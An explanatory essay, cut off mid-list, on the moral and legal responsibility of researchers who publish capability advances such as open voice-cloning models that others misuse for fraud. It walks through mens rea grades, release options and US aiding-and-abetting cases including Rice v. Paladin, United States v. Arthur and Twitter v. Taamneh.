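# Moral and legal responsibility of researchers who publish capability advances that others misuse

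## Publication, misuse and the kinds of responsibility

Researchers often publish capability advances, such as methods, code, datasets or trained AI models that let people do new things or do existing things more cheaply. Some people will use these advances to hurt others, and lawyers and moral philosophers disagree about how far the researchers should be held responsible for that harm. Most of the court cases are American. Misuse here means a wrongful use of a publication by someone other than its author. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) similarly defines misuse as the intentional use of AI for harmful ends, which excludes accidents and incompetence.

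In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) urged AI researchers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on. One of the threats they expected was speech synthesis for impersonation, and fraudsters now make calls using the cloned voice of a relative in distress. Losses from these calls came to a little over $5 million in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. That was a small part of the $893 million lost to AI-related scams that year, about which the FBI counted 22,364 complaints (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026).

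One invented case will serve as the example throughout. A researcher publishes a method for cloning voices, with the code and the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work). She warns in the paper that people could use it for fraud. A stranger downloads the model, feeds it a short clip of a man's voice, calls the man's mother in that voice and talks her into sending $20,000.

Both parts of this example happen in reality, and only the link between a particular release and a particular theft is invented. Arata and Kurihara (2026), in *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, released the code and weights of a voice-cloning model with a caution about impersonation and fraud. Foran (2026), in *‘It sounded like my brother’*, reports on an Ontario woman who lost more than $12,000 after a call from someone she took for her brother. Arshad (2026) reports on a crueler case in *Scammers used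 AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*.

### Four states of mind

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that an offence requires. Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute finished in 1962, has four grades of it: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. England (2022) writes in *Stated Culpability Requirements* that the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability. Some states adopted the wording almost whole, as New Hampshire did in its *General Requirements of Culpability*. The grades are illustrated below with four variants of the example, in which the researcher does much the same thing with a different state of mind.

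Suppose a researcher has a grudge against the banks and releases a model so that people will steal with it. The warning in her paper is meant to hide this aim, or perhaps to advertise the model to fraudsters. Under the Model Penal Code, a person acts purposely toward a result when it is her "conscious object" to cause it. The likelihood of the result does not matter, so she acts purposely even if she doubts that anyone will use the model for fraud.

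Suppose a researcher with ordinary scientific ambitions receives a message from a man who gives his own name, says he plans to phone a former colleague's mother in the son's voice and ask for money, and asks where to find the weights. She sends him the link, as she does for everyone who asks. She does not want the theft, but she knows about the plan. Under the Model Penal Code, a person acts knowingly toward a fact when she is aware of it, and toward a result when she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. For facts, awareness of a high probability is enough, unless she actually believes the opposite. Thinking that the man might have been joking will therefore not help her, though being convinced that he was might. It is less certain that the mother will fall for the call than that the man intends to make it, so the researcher may be no more than reckless toward that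 result. The Code assesses culpability separately for each element of an offence, so a person can act knowingly toward one element and recklessly toward another.

The third variant is the ordinary one and fits the warning in her paper. The researcher knows that some users will commit fraud, but not which ones. Lawyers call this generalized knowledge, and it is the hardest of the four variants to classify. Suppose 100,000 people download the model and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being a fraudster. The researcher can then be 99.99% confident that any given downloader is honest, but the chance that at least one is a fraudster is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000, or about 99.995%. She is almost certain that somebody will attempt a fraud with her model, but has taken only a small risk that this man will rob this mother. Much of the law on manuals and tools depends on which of those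 descriptions a court adopts.

If a court treats a researcher as having run a risk, she is reckless only if she consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if doing so was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in her situation. That judgement takes into account the nature and purpose of her conduct, so the value of the research is part of the definition of recklessness, even before anyone raises it as an excuse. For example, a voice model may give speech back to people who have lost it, and a researcher who foresaw some fraud but released the model to help them may not have been reckless at all.

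In the last variant, the researcher never considered the risk of misuse, and her paper contains no warning. She cannot have disregarded a risk she did not notice, but she is negligent under the Code if she should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and her failure to see it was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Civil courts use a lower standard, under which an ordinary failure of reasonable care is enough. Some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves blame for failing to think of something, especially when the blame carries a criminal sentence. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me*, discusses two replies, from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, both of which appeal to capacities. Hart holds that the researcher is responsible because she was able to think about fraud and to act on the thought. That seems right for someone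 who works on cloned speech for a living, but much less so for a mathematician whose theorem is used in a speech model ten years later.

Proof of purpose also satisfies a requirement of knowledge, and proof of knowledge satisfies a requirement of recklessness. If a statute doesn't specify a mental element, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a researcher who never thought about fraud falls outside most offences. In all four variants, the stranger commits the theft and is the principal. The researcher could share his guilt only through the law of aiding and abetting, which has its own rules about how much a helper must know or want.

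### Causing, blame, guilt, compensation and prevention

The question "Is she responsible for the theft?" can have several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's classification to distinguish causal responsibility, moral responsibility, legal liability and the duties of a role. Legal liability includes both criminal guilt and the civil obligation to pay compensation.

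Causal responsibility is the least demanding of these kinds. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the event. Here the set includes the model, the clip of the son's voice, the mother's telephone number and the stranger's decision to call her. Without the model, the other conditions in the set would not have been sufficient for this call, so the researcher who made it is a cause of the theft in every variant. This settles very little about blame, because she would also be a cause if a burglar had copied the weights from a locked drive in her office, and nobody would blame her for that.

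Porter and colleagues set further conditions for blame. The researcher must have been able to act otherwise and to foresee what might follow, and she must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe each other. She can also be to blame without having caused any harm. In the case of the researcher who wants fraudsters to succeed, suppose the stranger ignores her model and uses a rival's. She had no part in the mother's loss, but she is still to blame for what she tried to do, arguably as much as if he had used her model.

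People can often be blamed for harm without being criminally guilty of it. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, describes a visitor who carelessly knocks over a valuable vase. The owner may rightly blame him, but under English law he has committed criminal damage only if he broke it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The researcher who never thought about fraud may well be in the same position. Duff also distinguishes being answerable for something from being liable for it. Morally, people have to explain the harms they cause, even by accident, and the explanation may clear them. In a criminal court, the defendant usually does not have to explain anything until the prosecution has proved both the act and the state of mind. The mother can therefore reasonably ask the researcher to explain herself in all four variants, including any in which a prosecutor could not.

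Liability to pay compensation does not always match moral blame or criminal guilt. A careless researcher who has committed no crime might still have to compensate the mother, if a court held that the researcher owed her a duty of care. The researcher's university might have to pay even if it did nothing wrong, since an employer can be liable for its staff's civil wrongs. The would-be accomplice whose model nobody used is the most blameworthy person in these examples, but has caused no loss to compensate.

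The remaining kind of responsibility concerns what the researcher does after the theft. Once she learns how the stranger used her model, she seems to have some duty to make the next theft less likely, even if she was blameless until then, because she understands the model better than almost anyone. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) makes a related point about the time before release, that authors must consider who will get their work even if they do nothing harmful with it themselves. Learning of the theft also changes the researcher's state of mind, so if she releases an improved version the following month, she can no longer plead that fraud did not occur to her.

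### What an author publishes, and what she still controls

How much she can do about the next theft depends on what she published. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. In the voice-cloning case, the important differences are between a paper, code, weights and a hosted service.

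A researcher who publishes only a paper can choose what to leave out of it but can't control how it is used afterwards. *VIPBench* (2026), a study of which cloned voices listeners accept as real, acknowledges that its findings could help fraudulent callers; the team released the benchmark but no guidance on making clones more convincing. Arata and Kurihara trained their model on about 170,000 hours of speech, and a thief working only from their paper would have to write the software, gather comparable recordings and pay for the computing. Published code would spare him the programming, and published weights would spare him nearly all of the work, since a model of this type needs only a short recording of the person he wants to imitate.

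In a hosted service, users send requests while the weights stay on the developer's machines. As Anderljung and Hazell point out, the developer can then filter requests, check who is asking, and cut off people who abuse the system. A developer can have these controls and still use them poorly. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a hosted Turkish voice-cloning system whose developers withhold the weights, label every output as AI-generated, and record each user's statement that the speaker has consented. They concede that this statement is the only barrier for quick "instant" clones. The stranger in the example would tick the box and carry on, but he would leave a record, and the developer could close his account.

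Researchers can also limit access instead of releasing everything or nothing. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) shares its cloned speech only for approved, non-commercial research, under an agreement that forbids impersonation and redistribution. Other developers use staged release, widening access step by step. An agreement lets the author hold signatories to account, but it does not physically stop them from passing on the files.

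Open weights are the extreme case, because nobody can call them back. A model is a set of files, and every download makes a complete working copy on a machine that the author does not control. She can delete her own copy and ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove theirs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, regard removal of that sort as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can find a copy that someone has stored or reposted. Nor can the author force a repair on anyone, since users adopt an update only if they want it. Built-in safeguards travel with the files and are open to tampering: users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note the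 resulting asymmetry. A developer who keeps a model closed can open it next year, and one who has opened it cannot close it again. (Readers cannot unlearn a paper either, but a paper does not clone a voice at the press of a key.)

Nearly every step the researcher in the example could take to prevent misuse of this model had to come before she uploaded it. By the time of the theft, she can withhold the next version and help banks and telephone companies detect cloned speech, but she cannot disable the copy on the stranger's laptop.

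### Good intentions and printed warnings

Most researchers whose work is used in a fraud will say in their defence that they meant well and that they warned people. Such warnings have become partly routine. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist that covers possible harms from misuse and suggests remedies such as gated release (reproduced in *Artificial Hivemind*, 2025). A warning may therefore reflect real concern or only the need to complete the form. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking. The researchers acknowledged possible misuse in 57% of the papers, but reported a concrete countermeasure in only 15% and released their code or prompts in half.

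Both defences are more complicated than they sound. Meaning well concerns motive, the further reason for which someone acts, and the researcher who sent the link to a self-declared fraudster may have had an excellent one. Does a good motive reduce her responsibility when she knew, or could easily have known, what would follow? The mother never read the paper containing the warning, though the stranger may have. The warning shows that the researcher took fraud seriously, but it is also evidence that she foresaw it. Does publishing it reduce her responsibility?

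## Instruction manuals and the law of aiding a crime

In the voice-cloning example, a court first has to decide what the law requires to prove that someone aided a crime, and whether publishing something to the whole world counts as aiding one. Only then can it consider the researcher's good intentions or her warning. The closest American cases concern manuals on killing people, making drugs and building bombs.

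### What a helper must do and want

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2, the general federal statute on aiding and abetting, a person who helps with a federal crime is punishable as though she had committed it. The prosecutor must prove that somebody committed the crime, that the defendant did something to further it, and that she meant to make it easier.

The intent requirement is demanding. In a report to Congress on bomb-making information, the Department of Justice (1997) traces it to Judge Learned Hand, who held in 1938 that a helper must have a "purposive attitude" toward the crime. She must want it to succeed, and it isn't enough that the crime will probably follow from her act. The Supreme Court adopted Hand's view in 1949, but not every court has followed it. In 1995 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, thought it enough that a helper believed her assistance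 would make the crime more likely to succeed, whether or not she cared. The researcher who sends the link to a self-declared fraudster is innocent under Hand's test but probably guilty under the Seventh Circuit's.

Section 2 requires an actual crime, so it does not cover help when no crime follows. If the self-declared fraudster was a police officer testing her, she aided no crime, even if she hoped the old woman would lose her savings. The Model Penal Code includes liability for attempts to aid, but federal law has no general offence of that kind.

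It is also unclear how much a helper must know about the person she helps. Courts have upheld the convictions of people who taught tax evasion to audiences, in one case at large public gatherings. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, went further in *United States v. Barnett* (1982). Barnett had placed a magazine advertisement for instructions on making the drug PCP. For $10 he mailed them, with the name of a chemical supplier, to a buyer he never met. The court held that this could amount to aiding the buyer's attempt to make the drug, and that using only words did not automatically give Barnett a defence. The dispute was about a search warrant, so the government needed only probable cause. Ten years later the Sixth Circuit required more of prosecutors. It found an indictment of a garden-supply shop inadequate because the indictment did not allege that the owners knew of any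 particular customer who planned to grow marijuana. The Department of Justice concluded that it was an open question whether publishing to the general public could ever count as aiding.

Victims can also sue a helper for compensation under state law, where the standard of intent may be lower. Hand thought it was enough in a civil case that the wrong was a natural consequence of what the defendant did. On that standard the mother could sue almost anyone who releases a voice-cloning model, since fraud is a natural consequence of releasing one. The main obstacle would be the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech against private lawsuits as well as prosecutions.

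### Advocating a crime and explaining how to commit one

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) concerned a Ku Klux Klan speaker who spoke of possible "revengeance" against the government. The Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. If this test applied to manuals, it would protect nearly all of them, because readers act on a manual weeks or months later, if ever.

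*Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949) supports the opposite conclusion. A union had picketed a distributor to force it into an agreement that broke a state law against restraint of trade, and claimed that picketing was speech. The Court replied that the Constitution does not protect speech or writing that is an integral part of a crime. Without this rule, there could be no law against conspiracy, extortion or perjury, which people commit mainly by talking. Neither decision dealt with instructions, and the legal scholar Eugene Volokh has since proposed a test for them.

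The Department of Justice argued that instructions can be protected speech or criminal aid, depending on why and to whom a person gives them. The First Amendment does not protect a lookout who tells burglars that someone is coming, even though he only conveys a fact. A professor of architecture may show students the blueprint of a bank, but if he gives it to robbers to help them, and they rob the bank, he is their accomplice, even if he copied it from a textbook. Researchers often defend themselves by saying that what they published was already public. That may affect how much harm they did, but on this view it does not excuse someone who supplied the information in order to help the crime.

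Congress had asked for the department's report after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on spreading bomb-making information for criminal purposes. The department's staff found at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress that were substantially about making such weapons. A suspect in a Kansas bombing case told investigators that he had worked from an article in *Reader's Digest*. Because so much material was in circulation, much of it written for engineers, farmers and soldiers, the department thought the Constitution would almost certainly not allow punishing someone for a text merely because some unknown reader would foreseeably misuse it. Courts had already refused to hold broadcasters and publishers liable when people imitated violence they had seen or read about.

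The department thought, however, that Congress could punish someone who publishes in order to help criminals, although her purpose would be hard to prove. It also thought, with less confidence, that Congress could punish someone who gives the information to a particular person while knowing that he plans a crime. The practical argument for treating this differently from ordinary publication is that an author can refuse a customer who announces that he is going to blow up a building and still sell to everybody else. She can avoid all risk of helping unknown criminals only by not publishing at all.

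### The *Hit Man* case

The department wrote while an appeal on these questions was pending. On the night of March 3, 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired him. Trevor had received a $2 million settlement for injuries that left him paralysed, and Lawrence stood to get the money if Trevor and Mildred died. More than a year earlier, Perry had ordered a book called *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* from Paladin, a mail-order publisher, and he followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

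Paladin asked the trial court to dismiss the suit without a trial, and for that purpose the two sides agreed to treat certain facts as true. Paladin conceded that it intended its marketing to attract and assist criminals, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book to plan murders for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The families conceded that Paladin also meant to sell to crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who merely fantasise about crime. Both sides accepted that Paladin had known nothing of Perry's plan.

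These admissions look extraordinary for a publisher, but they made some sense as a strategy. If the First Amendment protected the book whatever Paladin intended, Paladin would win without anyone examining its intentions. The strategy worked in the trial court. The judge found that *Brandenburg* protected the book because it "merely teaches" murder and does not incite anyone to it. The judge also thought that Maryland's law on civil aiding and abetting did not cover these facts.

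In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and its southern neighbours, unanimously reversed that decision. Judge Luttig wrote that the trial judge had misread *Brandenburg*, which protected the abstract teaching that violence is morally right or necessary, not a manual of techniques. He thought the instructions were so detailed that it was as if the instructor were standing beside the killer. He treated them as a form of help under *Giboney* and described *Barnett* as indistinguishable in principle. The panel sent the case back to the lower court for trial.

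Most importantly for researchers, Luttig accepted that the First Amendment might sometimes prevent liability where a publisher merely foresaw or knew that people could misuse the information. Otherwise, anyone who publishes to a large and mixed audience would face an intolerable risk of being sued. He did not need to decide this, because Paladin had conceded intent. Near the end of the opinion, however, he assumed that foreseeability or knowledge would not be enough for liability over instructions for activities that are lawful, or lawful in some circumstances. He thought that suits over such manuals would very rarely reach a jury. This assumption is not binding, but cloning a voice is lawful in many circumstances, so a paper that explains how to do it is much closer to the manuals Luttig wanted to protect than to *Hit Man*.

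### What remains without the stipulations

Few publishers will again admit what Paladin admitted, so it matters a great deal whether the case against it would have survived without the admissions. Paladin tried to take back the main one, saying that by "intended" it had meant only that it knew some criminals would read and use the book. According to the Department of Justice, Paladin compared itself to Stephen King, who presumably knows that some reader will imitate his novels.

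The Fourth Circuit refused to let Paladin reinterpret the stipulation, and added that a jury could infer intent without it from four kinds of evidence taken together. The book was presented in its own text as a set of instructions for murder. It also contained passages encouraging readers to kill and meant to overcome their scruples. Paladin's catalogue, which was almost the only way to get the book, seemed to appeal to criminals. Finally, the court could see no lawful use for the book. Notices in the catalogue and on the cover, such as "for academic study only!", made no difference because the judges thought Paladin had included them to titillate.

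The book's exhortations to kill are strong evidence of intent, but the argument from marketing is much weaker. The court said a jury could conclude that Paladin had in effect distributed the book only to murderers and would-be murderers. But Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies by then, and it is difficult to believe that more than a few buyers were seriously planning to kill anyone. Most were presumably the writers and fantasists Paladin had mentioned. If so, the inference to intent rests mainly on the book's text.

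A second lawsuit soon raised the question in another court. In 1998 Robert Jones ordered *Hit Man* and used it in an attempt to murder Bobby Joe Wilson for her life insurance. Wilson survived and sued Paladin in Oregon for $4.7 million, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *'Hit Man' publisher sued again by a victim of manual user* (2000). Paladin stipulated nothing about its intentions this time, but in *Wilson v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (2001), Magistrate Judge Coffin still allowed the claims of aiding and abetting to go forward. He agreed with the Fourth Circuit about the four kinds of evidence and added a fifth, that Paladin had kept selling the book as before even though it knew what Perry had done with it. He dismissed Wilson's claims that Paladin had been negligent and had sold a defective product, reasoning that they concerned the book's content and would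 have to pass the *Brandenburg* test.

Neither case reached a jury. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* reports that Paladin's insurer settled both, and that Paladin agreed to stop selling the book as part of the settlement with the Maryland families. The two rulings therefore show only that a jury could have found that Paladin intended to help murderers, not that it would have.

### A statute on teaching people to make bombs

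Criminal prosecutors faced a further difficulty that the families in Maryland did not. If the police arrest a bomber before he commits any crime, the person who taught him has not aided one. To close this gap, the Department of Justice proposed a rewritten version of Feinstein's ban, and in 1999 Congress enacted a very similar text as 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2). The statute covers teaching people how to make or use explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject. It creates two offences, and neither requires that anyone go on to commit a crime.

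Part A applies to a person who teaches or distributes the information intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, even if she has no particular reader in mind.

Part B applies if she gives the information to a person "knowing that such person intends" to use it for a federal crime of violence, even if she does not want the crime to happen.

The wording of Part B avoids a problem of proof. Under the Model Penal Code, knowing a future result means being practically certain of it, and a bookseller can rarely be that certain that a customer will carry out his threats. But Part B concerns what the customer intends now, and the department argued that awareness of a high probability should be enough to show that the seller knew of that intent.

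### *United States v. Arthur*

Prosecutors hardly used Part B for more than twenty years. One of the first people they charged under it was Christopher Arthur, whose North Carolina company, Tackleberry Solutions, sold manuals and training to people who wanted to defend themselves against a tyrannical government. In a disclaimer in its manual on improvised explosives, the company described the methods as wartime tactics, warned that some might be highly illegal, said it did not advocate using them to hurt the innocent, and told readers to know their local laws.

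In 2020, after a fatal incident involving one of Arthur's customers, FBI agents searched the customer's house and found six of Arthur's manuals and fourteen live pipe bombs identical to those the manuals described. But prosecutors eventually based the charge of teaching on a lesson Arthur gave in person, not on the manuals. The FBI had sent an informant known as "Buckshot", who paid Arthur for the training. He told Arthur that federal firearms agents had been to his house and would probably return, and that he wanted to be ready for them. Arthur spent three hours teaching him how to defend the house against the agents, including with explosives.

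A jury convicted Arthur on all counts, and the judge sentenced him to 300 months in prison: 240 for the lesson and 60 for possessing a silencer without a serial number. Shorter sentences for other illegal weapons ran at the same time. The lesson would not have been a crime under the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, because Buckshot was never going to attack anybody.

On appeal, Arthur argued that Part B was overbroad, meaning that it would punish so much protected speech by other people that the court should strike it down altogether. He did not claim that the First Amendment protected what he said to Buckshot. To succeed, he had to show that Part B's unconstitutional applications were realistic and far out of proportion to its lawful ones. In *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025), two of the three judges on the Fourth Circuit panel found that he had not shown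 this.

Judge Agee, for the majority, relied on *Giboney*. If Buckshot had asked for explosives instead of a lesson, and Arthur had handed them over knowing what they were for, nobody would doubt that this was an integral part of the planned crime. Agee thought that teaching Buckshot to make the explosives was functionally no different. Arthur objected that conspiracy, solicitation and the other standard examples of unprotected speech all require the speaker to intend a crime, whereas Part B requires only knowledge. Agee replied that neither the Supreme Court nor his own court had ever limited the category in that way. A person who deliberately instructs someone she knows to be planning violence facilitates it, whatever she hopes will happen. *Rice* had left open whether knowledge could be enough, and the court has now said that it can be when the speaker knows of a particular person's plan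 for a violent crime.

Agee's claim that Buckshot could not have committed his intended crime without Arthur's instruction is doubtful. The Department of Justice had found in 1997 that anyone who wanted instructions for a bomb could easily get them, and Buckshot could have gone to a library. But the majority did not need this claim, because the professor who gives robbers a blueprint is their accomplice even if they could have found it at city hall. Arthur also did more than pass on general information, since he spent three hours fitting his advice to one man's house and one set of victims.

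Judge Gregory's dissent begins with the breadth of the statute. Courts have held that even gasoline and methane can be explosives, and Part B covers any information "pertaining to, in whole or in part" their manufacture or use. Almost any chemistry lesson fits that description, so the statute relies almost entirely on the requirement of knowledge to separate innocent teachers from guilty ones. Gregory thought that requirement too weak. Juries may infer knowledge when a defendant has deliberately avoided finding something out. He imagined a professor about to lecture on combustion who gets a letter from a prospective listener describing malicious plans, or sees one wearing a T-shirt that suggests a liking for violence. A cautious professor might cancel the lecture. She can always tell whether she is breaking a law that depends on her own intent, but she may not know what her listeners intend.

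The T-shirt is a poor example, because it would not make anyone aware of a high probability that its wearer was planning a bombing. The letter is a much better example, and it also fairly describes the situation of the researcher who hears from the self-declared fraudster, except that she is answering one man and the professor is addressing an audience. Gregory's other main point was that the statute punishes people for sharing facts that are already public, which burdens the speaker without keeping the facts from the listener. He would have accepted a law that required intent, as Part A does.

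### When the author learns of the plan

At the oral argument, Arthur's lawyer raised the hypothetical of someone who publishes information about explosives online to a broad audience and later learns that a reader intends to use it for a crime. The hypothetical raises the question of whether she must then withdraw the information or face prosecution.

Footnote 11 of the Fourth Circuit majority's opinion describes a person who sends a book on bomb-making to ten people, one of whom then writes back to say that he will use it for a violent crime. In the majority's view, the sender has not violated Part B, because he must know of the plan at the time he sends the book. The majority added that it was not clear that a speaker would be liable even for leaving the material up after learning of such a plan.

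This is harder to apply to a file on a website, which produces a new copy for every visitor, than to a parcel of books. Suppose a researcher learns on Monday that a man is planning a crime with her model, and on Tuesday he downloads it from a page she has left online. If she distributed the model once, when she uploaded it, she learned of his plan too late for that knowledge to matter. If she distributes it again with each download, she knew of his plan a day before he received it. The majority's remarks favour the first reading, but the reader in the footnote already had his book, whereas this man had not yet downloaded the model when she learned of his plan.

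The government had argued that Part A is the natural provision for publication to the world at large, and in footnote 12 the majority called this a good point without deciding the matter. Part B covers giving information to a person while knowing what "such person" intends, which suggests teaching aimed at somebody specific rather than information "just sent out into the ether". On this reading, someone who publishes to everybody commits an offence only if she intends the crime.

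A researcher who knows a man's plans could go to prison for emailing him dangerous files, while another who posts the same files where he and everyone else can find them might not. This is a little strange, since posting the files does nothing to make his crime less likely. The department's practical argument explains why a court might accept the difference. Refusing one man is easy, but withholding a publication deprives all its honest readers. The same argument is awkward for researchers who release their models only to approved applicants. Because they deal with identifiable people who state their purposes, they are more likely than others to acquire the knowledge that Part B punishes, and they are better able to act on it by turning the applicant down.

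### The four researchers

Section 842(p)(2) does not apply to the voice-cloning example, because the model is not a weapon and telephone fraud is not a crime of violence. (The section might apply to a model for designing toxins, since federal law counts weapons that use toxins as weapons of mass destruction.) But the courts' reasoning about purpose, knowledge and wide publication extends beyond bombs and can apply to each version of the researcher.

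The researcher with a grudge against the banks wants people to steal. She is the most culpable of the four, yet she could easily be the one who goes unpunished. Under *Rice*, publishing to a wide audience does not protect her, and neither does her warning if a jury decides that it was a pretence. But that would be hard to prove. Her paper does not praise fraud, and her model has obvious lawful uses, so most of the evidence that counted against Paladin is missing. Unless she advertised the model to criminals or confided in someone, she looks like an honest colleague. A prosecutor would also have to show that the stranger used her model and not a rival's, and might have to persuade the court that she could aid a thief she had never heard of.

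The researcher who answers the self-declared fraudster knows what he is planning but does not want it to happen. Under Hand's test, she would not be guilty of aiding and abetting a federal crime. Some states have broader laws. New York's offence of criminal facilitation covers people who provide the means of committing a crime while believing it probable that the recipient intends one. The First Amendment probably would not help her much after *Arthur*, at least in the Fourth Circuit, because her email is comparable to Arthur's lesson. She could reply that the majority was considering a statute about bombs and might be less willing to accept one about fraud. She could also argue that she sent only a link that anybody could have found, without advising the man on how to rob this particular woman.

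The ordinary researcher, who is almost certain that somebody will misuse her model but has no idea who, is much safer. She has the kind of knowledge that Paladin, in its revised account, admitted having. The Department of Justice thought the First Amendment would not allow liability on that basis, and the Fourth Circuit assumed the same for instructions on lawful activities. Part B, as the majority in *Arthur* read it, requires a specific recipient. The likelihood that there will be some fraudster among 100,000 downloaders does not seem to matter to the courts here.

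Her position changes somewhat if she hears about the theft and then releases an improved model. In *Wilson v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, continued sales after a known crime were evidence of intent. But the inference was strong because Paladin had no convincing innocent reason to keep selling a murder manual. A researcher who keeps releasing a voice model to help people who have lost their speech talk again has a very good reason, and a jury that believed her would have little cause to think she wanted the fraud.

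The researcher who never thought about fraud did not act with the purpose of helping a thief and did not know she might be helping one, so she has not aided and abetted anyone under any of the tests these courts considered. The mother would have to sue her for carelessness, and Judge Coffin dismissed that kind of claim even against the publisher of *Hit Man*.

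## Supplying lawful tools that some users will abuse

The judges who heard the *Hit Man* case could see no lawful use for the book. A voice-cloning model has many lawful uses, as does most published research. The researcher in the example is therefore less like Paladin than like a grocer who sells sugar to everyone, including people who distil illegal whiskey from it. American courts have had to decide for decades whether such a supplier, who is sure that some customers are criminals but cannot say which, is an accomplice to those customers' crimes.

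### Sugar, morphine and an answering service

*United States v. Falcone* (1940) concerned wholesalers in New York State who sold sugar, yeast and cans in a trade that supplied illegal stills. A jury convicted them of conspiring with the distillers. Judge Learned Hand reversed the convictions, even assuming the sellers knew where their goods were going. He thought a seller of ordinary goods does not join a crime merely by failing to turn a customer away. The seller must promote the crime, make it his own and have some stake in its outcome. The Supreme Court affirmed on narrower grounds, because nobody had shown that the sellers knew of a conspiracy.

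In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that had supplied morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. According to the opinion, Tate had at first bought a variety of drugs, but in the last two years he ordered almost nothing except morphine. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The company gave him special discounts on his biggest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. It carried on after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

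The size of Tate's orders showed that the company knew what he was doing, and the discounts showed that it wanted him to do more of it. The Court also considered it important that morphine was a restricted drug, because a large order for morphine has far fewer innocent explanations than a large order for sugar. Neither kind of evidence is likely to exist against a developer who releases an open-weight model. A fraudster downloads one copy, like everybody else, and nothing about the download reveals his purpose.

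In *People v. Lauria* (1967), prosecutors charged the owner of a telephone answering service with conspiring with customers he knew were prostitutes. A California appeals court said that a jury could infer from such knowledge that a supplier intended to further the crime if he charged criminals inflated prices, if his product had no legitimate use, or if criminals bought far more than lawful demand could explain or made up a large share of his business. The court found none of these circumstances and ruled for Lauria. But it added that knowledge alone might be enough to show intent when the crime is serious. It doubted that the owner of an answering service could keep taking messages for someone he knew was collecting a ransom and then defend himself by claiming indifference.

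That last suggestion appeals to common sense, but it is hard to reconcile with Hand, who made the supplier's attitude decisive however serious the crime. It is also of little use against a supplier who knows only that some customers will commit crimes, because the kidnapper in Lauria's hypothetical is a particular customer whom the owner could cut off.

### Suppliers who treat everyone alike

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court considered suppliers with millions of customers. The family of a man killed by an ISIS member in an Istanbul nightclub sued social-media companies under a statute on aiding terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms and did too little to stop it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) reports that they defined aiding and abetting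 as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* points out that the Court worried a looser test would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods.

*Taamneh* did not settle exactly what a helper must intend. Mentzer (2025) observes that the Court decided the case mainly on the principle that people are not usually liable for failing to act, and that it left questions about state of mind to older cases, which have rarely been clear. The Court said more about intent two years later.

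Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute bars most lawsuits over the criminal use of guns, so Mexico had to show that the companies had themselves broken the law, and it argued that they had aided dealers who sold to traffickers. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Kagan, writing for all nine justices, adopted Hand's test, that a helper must want the crime to succeed, and drew three consequences from it:

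- A helper usually aids a specific crime. A supplier can aid a whole category of wrongdoing, but only if her participation is correspondingly "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".
- Failing to prevent a crime rarely counts as aiding it, unless the law separately imposes a duty to act.
- Routine business that occasionally happens to help a criminal is unlikely to count, even if the merchant knows that some fraction of customers will misuse the goods.

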